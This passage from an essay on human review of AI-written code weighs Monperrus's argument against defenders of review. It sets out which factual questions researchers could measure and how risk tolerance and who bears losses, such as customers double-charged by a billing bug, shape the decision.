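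Still, being responsible for a change doesn't require reading every line before the merge. Managers already answer for code they have never read. They can do this because somebody on the team understands the code and can repair it. If nobody does, naming an owner only determines who is blamed. Comprehension audits would test whether the team can explain its code, regardless of when they read it.

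### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Monperrus's exceptions bring him closer to defenders of human review than his paper's title suggests. He and they would both have a person review changes to payment code. They disagree about whether people need to review the routine bug fixes and small features that make up most of the work.

Much of that disagreement is about facts that researchers could measure:

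- how many serious defects a person would catch after good AI reviewers have finished
- how often different models miss the same defect
- whether agents can recognize that they lack a requirement
- how quickly a team that has stopped reading its code can take over when an agent fails

Researchers could study the first two by giving people and several models the same code changes with known defects. Studying the last would require following teams for a year or more, and Monperrus also calls for long-term studies of teams that stop requiring human review.

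Even if people agreed on all of these facts, they would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose everyone agreed that dropping human review would let one extra serious defect through in every 500 routine changes and get each change to users a day sooner. A photo app company might gladly accept this, while a hospital might not. Companies face a similar choice about code that works but that nobody on the team can explain. Some may accept a rare, long outage in exchange for faster development, but others may not survive one.

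Those who decide whether a person reads the code also don't bear all of the loss. The billing company saves the reviewer's time on the retry change, but its customers pay twice. They might reasonably want a person to read the code that charges them, even if the company calculates that the review isn't worth the time.
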